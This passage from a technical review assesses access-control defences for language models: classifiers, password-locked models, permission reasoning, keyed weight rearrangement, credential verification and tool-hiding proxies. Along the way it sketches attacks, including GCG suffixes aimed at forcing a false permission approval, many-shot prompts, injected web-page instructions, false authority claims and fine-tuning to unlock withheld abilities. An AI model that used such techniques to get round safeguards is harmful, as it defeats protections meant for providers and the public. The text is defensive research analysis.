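Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial success is of limited use for a long technical process. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of a full answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. They offer this as an illustration rather than an estimate and acknowledge that real steps aren't independent. An attacker can also retry each step that fails.

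Both calculations depend on failures being unrelated, but an attacker looks for prompts on which the defences fail together. Developers can make such prompts rarer by combining defences that use different information, although a patient attacker needs to find only one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores and a separate classifier's were less closely correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks.

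The best-tested defences are also limited in scope. The long human tests of the classifiers were about weapons capable of mass casualties, so they don't show how well similar classifiers would prevent fraud, harassment or insults. The classifiers protect only models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the classifiers and the added warnings, and undo the safety training with further fine-tuning.

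The acceptable failure rate depends on the product. If an attack makes a shopping assistant rude once in a thousand attempts, the company can probably tolerate it. The same rate may be unacceptable for instructions that could be used to kill many people, because the attacker can make a thousand attempts. Some restrictions depend on who is asking rather than on whether the content is dangerous. In the medical assistant example, a classifier could detect dosing details in an answer, but it couldn't determine from the conversation whether the user was really a pharmacist.

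## Moving access control out of the prompt

Several research groups have tried to check authorisation outside the text a model reads. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose a secret key that rearranges some of the model's weights. They argue that this key is less susceptible to common attacks than a password in the prompt, and cite the many-shot and suffix papers as examples of such attacks.

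The paper's three robustness tests cover fine-tuning, incomplete keys and statistical traces in the weights. It tests neither many-shot jailbreaking nor adversarial suffixes, so the claim is a prediction based on the design.

### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest form of access control is a secret phrase that the user types, and El Feghali and colleagues describe three versions. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) made password-locked models by fine-tuning them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse every instruction that lacked the right key phrase. SudoLM (2025) requires the phrase only for chosen subjects.

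An outsider can't easily guess a good password, so it is better evidence of who the user is than the words "I am a pharmacist". But in these designs the model itself has to recognise the password. An ordinary program rejects any password that isn't an exact match, however close. A model has only learned to behave differently after certain tokens, and other tokens might cause the same change. If the model refuses requests that lack the password, an attacker could use GCG to search for a suffix that makes it begin its reply by agreeing, as in other GCG attacks.

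El Feghali and colleagues cite evidence against passwords that comes from fine-tuning. They report Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that a small number of demonstrations can recover the locked abilities. Unlike the examples in a many-shot prompt, these demonstrations are training examples that change the model's weights. The finding matters a great deal for open models, which anyone can fine-tune, but it doesn't show that a prompt can unlock a model that a company hosts.

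El Feghali and colleagues blame this weakness on the password being part of the input. A more likely cause is that the restricted ability is still in the weights, where a little training can bring it back. The same fine-tuning would presumably work even if separate software checked the password, as long as the model had only learned to withhold the ability.

### Permissions that the model has to apply

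*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves permissions in the input but no longer keeps them secret. Software writes the user's permission labels into the system prompt and attaches labels to documents and tools. The researchers fine-tune the model to write, before it answers, which permission the request needs, then which permissions the user has, and then whether they match.

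Three small models were tested on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber-security. When users had permission for the wrong subject, the models gave unauthorised answers at most 0.27% of the time under any attack. Users with no permissions got unauthorised answers from Qwen3-1.7B more often, 6.5% of the time without an attack and up to 9.1% with one.

SudoLM did far worse in the same tests. With mismatched permissions and no attack, it answered between 79% and 100% of the time. However, Li and colleagues trained this version themselves and gave it several permission labels to compare, which is harder than recognising one secret phrase. It also performed badly for authorised users, getting 24% of the WMDP questions right on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 48% for the original model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well SudoLM works in its intended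 setting.

Li and colleagues tested handwritten jailbreaks, persuasive rewordings and PAIR, but not many-shot prompts or optimised suffixes. Those two would be a harder test, because the answer depends on a passage the model writes itself. When they inserted a false judgement into that passage, such as a permission mismatch for an authorised user, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. They take this as a sign that the reasoning controls the answer. An attacker would want the opposite error, a false approval. A suffix search could target the phrase "the permissions match", and a many-shot prompt could show a hundred checks that all end in approval.

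Another approach is to authenticate the user outside the model and then pass the result to it. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), a different system from SudoLM, hides the result in the wording of the question. After the provider authenticates the user, a small language model rewrites the question. It can always use the 500 most common words, but it draws more on one half of the rarer words for experts and on the other half for everyone else. The main model learns to answer restricted questions only when they are worded in the experts' vocabulary.

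Users can't simply imitate that vocabulary, because the software rewrites every question. The rewriting would probably also break up a gibberish suffix. But the main model still has to respond correctly to the signal. When an ordinary user asked questions from a medical exam, a fine-tuned GPT-4o refused all of them, but GPT-4.1-mini refused only 63.8%, even without an attack.

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant shared by five company departments. The same model could answer for all five and had to keep the answers apart. Their method pushes the model's activations towards those typical of the user's department and away from those of the others. They assume that nobody can steal an account, so the system always has the user's correct department. Even then, attackers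 who claimed a different role in the prompt succeeded in 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 28% to 31% when the access rules were in the system prompt.

### Separate models and modules

A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the restricted knowledge out of the model that ordinary users use. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers separate models highly robust because an attacker can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. But a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of models.

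Modules are an alternative that takes fewer resources. In AdapterSwap, as El Feghali and colleagues describe it, each subject has its own adapter, a small set of added weights, and the system loads only those the user may access. FlexOlmo trains larger expert modules independently, and the operator can include or exclude each one. Locket's adapters instead add refusals, so the model keeps the underlying ability.

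Withholding a module only helps if the base model doesn't contain the knowledge in that module. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains a sub-model for each subject and gives users without permissions the base model. Those users still got many correct answers, because the base model already contained a good deal of knowledge about the restricted subjects.

Wybitul suggests building a model that stores its knowledge of a subject such as virology in one expert module. When that module became active, software would check the user's authorisation before letting the answer continue. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge stored in it. The idea is still theoretical, and it depends on training that cleanly separates virology from the rest of biology.

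### How a key can rearrange the weights

El Feghali and colleagues want to publish all of a model's weights and still restrict some of its abilities, so they object to secret modules, which would require a developer to withhold part of the model. Their key is a list of swaps and contains no weights. One entry might swap a neuron (a small computing unit) in layer 3 with another in layer 9, while other entries swap whole attention heads. The weights keep their values but act at a different stage of the computation, which changes the model's behavior.

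The key for the smaller of their two models, which has 180 million parameters, lists 878 neuron swaps and two attention-head swaps. Together these swaps move about 5% of the weights. The larger model has 650 million parameters.

Rearranging an ordinary model only damages it. When the researchers shuffled 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore trained new models to work in both arrangements:

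1. They generate a random key, which determines which weights will move.
2. They train the model on public English text in both arrangements. Errors in the keyed arrangement adjust all the weights, while errors in the public arrangement adjust only those that never move. The public version thus learns to rely less on the movable weights.
3. They apply the key and fine-tune the movable weights on private data, leaving the other 95% unchanged.
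4. They publish the weights in the public arrangement and give the key to authorised users.

The fine-tuning in step 3 could also change the public version, which contains the same movable weights. The researchers discourage this with a penalty:

loss = loss on private data with the key + β × change in the public version's predictions

A larger β protects the public version better but makes it harder for the keyed version to learn.

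In the clearest test, the private data described 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The 180-million-parameter model recalled the facts about all 400 with the key and about none without it. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version did not improve. In a test of following instructions, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public version's was about 15%.

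The researchers then simulated an attacker with the published weights. They fine-tuned the public version on half of the invented people and asked it about the other half. It learned the first half perfectly but got nothing right about the rest, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any of the people performed the same.

This is good evidence that a little fine-tuning doesn't unlock all the stored facts. But knowing one person's salary doesn't help predict another's, so the test was easy for the defence. An attacker who fine-tuned the public version on Spanish text would teach it Spanish. The researchers did not test the fine-tuning attack on Spanish or on following instructions, which are more like the skills a developer might want to restrict.

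An incomplete key was almost useless. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps. The researchers compare this to a cryptographic secret, though they acknowledge that they have no proof of security. The number of possible keys is enormous. With N units that could move and k swaps, it is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

Six units and two swaps give 45 keys. Specifying the correct key for the smaller model takes about 48,000 bits.

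But a huge number of possible keys doesn't make the scheme secure. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve these ciphers in newspaper puzzles by counting letters. The published weights also contain clues, because the movable neurons tend to have smaller weights after fine-tuning. A simple detector that knew how many neurons to look for found them with a score of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect. It couldn't tell which neurons belonged to the same swap, but a better attack might start from its results.

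### Whether it matters where the key is

A developer could use a secret rearrangement of the weights only to switch off refusals, in a model whose public version already has all the restricted knowledge. This key would act on the weights, as El Feghali and colleagues recommend, but an attacker could still run GCG against the public version to try to extract that knowledge. A website could instead check a password with ordinary software and connect authorised users to a second model with extra knowledge. Although the password is text, no suffix sent to the public model could extract knowledge that only the second model has.

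The restricted ability is therefore protected because the version an attacker can use doesn't have it. Keeping the key out of the prompt doesn't by itself remove the ability from that version.

By this standard, the prediction about the two attacks is plausible for the invented people. Many-shot prompts make a model more likely to do things it can already do, and a hundred examples of other people's salaries don't reveal the one the attacker wants. GCG needs a target text, and an attacker who could write the correct salary into it would already know that salary.

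Access control is less certain to work for skills. Language models can learn tasks from examples in the prompt, so a long prompt of worked examples might teach the public version part of a restricted skill without unlocking anything. The test of the invented people also counted only the model's most likely answer. The model could still assign slightly higher probabilities to the true facts, and a better prompt might raise them further. Researchers could check by comparing the negative log-likelihood of the true facts with that of equally plausible false ones.

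A key also can't protect an authorised session from the text that enters it. If a pharmacist unlocks the dosing details and then asks the model to summarise a web page, any instructions hidden in the page reach the model while the restricted ability is switched on. Transferred suffixes rarely worked on the closed models in the 2026 agent study, but plainly worded injections sometimes did.

### Evidence that an attacker can copy

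A system can also fail without any jailbreak. If a medical assistant's instructions require only that users say they are pharmacists, an assistant that follows them perfectly will give dosing details to anyone who falsely says so. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (July 2026) contains a theorem about how much help such a system must give attackers.

The theorem concerns answers that could help either a professional or an attacker, such as an analysis of a software flaw. It assumes that the attacker can send the same request as the professional, claim the same purpose and give the same replies to any questions. The system then cannot tell them apart, so both receive the same mix of answers.

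Suppose there are three possible answers, with these invented values:

| Answer | Value to the professional | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| General advice on fixing the flaw | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Complete analysis | 1 | 0.9 |

If professionals need an average value of 0.8, the system could give general advice half the time and the complete analysis half the time:

professional: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8

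attacker: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.55

Giving the complete analysis 80% of the time and refusing otherwise would also be worth 0.8 to professionals, but it would be worth 0.72 to attackers. No mix of these three answers brings the attacker's value below 0.55. The theorem defines this floor as

Γ(q) = the lowest average attacker value of any mix worth at least q to professionals

A better set of answers can lower the floor, but a longer interview or a better classifier can't, because the attacker passes every check that the professional passes. If the developer found an answer with a value of 0.8 to the professional and only 0.3 to the attacker, the floor would drop to 0.3. It can't reach zero as long as every useful answer has some value to an attacker.

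The proof is short, and the result is close to common sense, because a system that can't tell two people apart has to treat them alike. The result's practical importance depends on how well real attackers can imitate professionals. The paper cites a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers split up their task and falsely claimed to represent a legitimate security organisation. Imperfect imitation may lower the floor, but by no more than the difference between the two groups' behaviour. A difference of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, would leave the attacker with at least 0.45.

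A credential can lower the floor further if it is hard to copy and predicts how people will use the answers. Suppose every professional has one, 5% of attackers have stolen one, and the system refuses everyone else. The average value to attackers falls from 0.55 to about 0.03 (0.05 × 0.55). An attacker with a stolen credential still gets the full 0.55, so the average reaches zero only if no attacker has one.

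The paper also derives a minimum standard for credentials. For a system to keep the attacker's value down to β,

β + d + η ≥ Γ(q)

Here d measures how differently the credential is distributed among legitimate and malicious users, and η allows for other behaviour that attackers can't copy. Both run from 0 to 1. If η is zero, lowering the attacker's value from 0.55 to 0.15 requires a d of at least 0.40, though a d that large doesn't guarantee that reduction. With such a d, someone who saw only the credentials could tell the two kinds of user apart at least 70% of the time, given equal numbers of each.

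The theorem covers models that a provider hosts. It doesn't apply to published weights, which users can run and modify themselves, so it doesn't directly support keyed weights.

### Checking who is asking

Wybitul proposes a credential system for hosted models. The provider works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decides what verification each category requires. In a biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns each answer to a category, and the system checks the user's credentials.

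The case for verifying users is strongest where a provider already refuses the requests. Verified professionals can then get answers, and no one else loses access. This needn't reduce safety if verification keeps out nearly all attackers. Restricting answers that are already available to everyone is harder to justify. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries.

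The credential check has to work with a content classifier. If an attacker disguises an answer so that the classifier labels it as basic biology, the system never checks for a certificate. Safety classifiers have improved a good deal, but skilled attackers have still found ways past them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced verification for cyber-security work. According to *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, as of July 2026 OpenAI's trusted-access tiers depended on identity and trust checks, account security and verified roles, and Anthropic had described a verification programme for security researchers. These checks add to the existing content safeguards.

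The paper gives no estimate of how well either programme separates attackers from professionals. Such an estimate would require data on how often people steal, lend or buy accounts, and on how often verified users misuse their access. The programmes show that companies can run credential checks, but not how much those checks reduce misuse.

### Restricting tools

Access control is simpler when it restricts actions. An AI agent can issue a refund only if the surrounding software gives it a tool to do so. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared telling a model which tools it may use with hiding the tools it may not use.

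The experiment, published in May 2026, used 200 tasks designed to tempt agents into choosing a forbidden tool. In one, an agent meant only to analyse data received a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer and demanding a refund. Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools. In the first condition, the model had no guidance. In the second, the system prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) checked a signed token stating the agent's role and removed forbidden tools before the model saw the list.

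| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. With the list in the prompt, false claims of authority still worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 22% of tasks.

The main test probably exaggerates how often prompts fail, because it forced the models to choose a tool every time. Uppala also ran a test in which the models could decline to call a tool. It included 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of them, with or without the proxy. Llama did so for only 13% with the list in the prompt and 29% with the proxy, though all the calls it made with the proxy were to permitted tools.

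The zeros for the proxy follow from its design, so they don't depend on the model or the wording of the attack. The proxy checks permissions again when the agent tries to use a tool, in case the model selects one that wasn't on its list. The same guarantee should hold against many-shot prompts and optimised suffixes, which Uppala did not test, because they could change which tool the model selects but not the role in the signed token. The checks took about 1.5 milliseconds in a typical request on a single machine.

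The proxy doesn't control how an agent uses a permitted tool. An attacker could still get an agent that is allowed to issue refunds to send one to the wrong person. Hiding tools also doesn't restrict what the model learned in training, so the medical assistant could still write down a dose without using a tool. If the restricted details were in a database instead of the model's weights, a proxy could keep them out of the model's input until the user had shown a valid credential.

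### What it costs

Stolen credentials are a problem for every version of this approach. Uppala's guarantee fails if someone steals the key that signs the tokens. A provider can cancel a stolen account or replace a signing key, but it can't recall copies of published weights, so a leaked rearrangement key would keep working on them indefinitely. El Feghali and colleagues point out that their keys are small enough to distribute easily, at under 13 kilobytes for the larger model. Their size also makes them easy to leak. Everyone in the same tier needs the same rearrangement, so a leaked key wouldn't identify the person who shared it.

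Verification also links people's questions to their real names. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and data leaks and recommends clear privacy policies and privacy-preserving logs. These measures might not reassure a patient asking about a stigmatised illness or a researcher investigating a government.

Some legitimate users won't have the required documents. A biosafety certificate that is common in one country may not exist in another, and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. Wybitul proposes manual approval for these users, which would take time and give the provider's staff discretion over who gets access.

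Keyed weights have also been tested only on two small models, the larger of which is less than a tenth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Developers can't add the key to an existing model, so they have to train a new one from the start. Training both the public and keyed arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation, but training the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps reduced the extra computation to about 5%. In a separate comparison, the public version needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model.

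The private data in these experiments was foreign languages, instruction-following examples and invented people, because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to need restricting. A larger model might work out restricted knowledge from the public science it has learned, and moving 5% of its weights would not prevent that.
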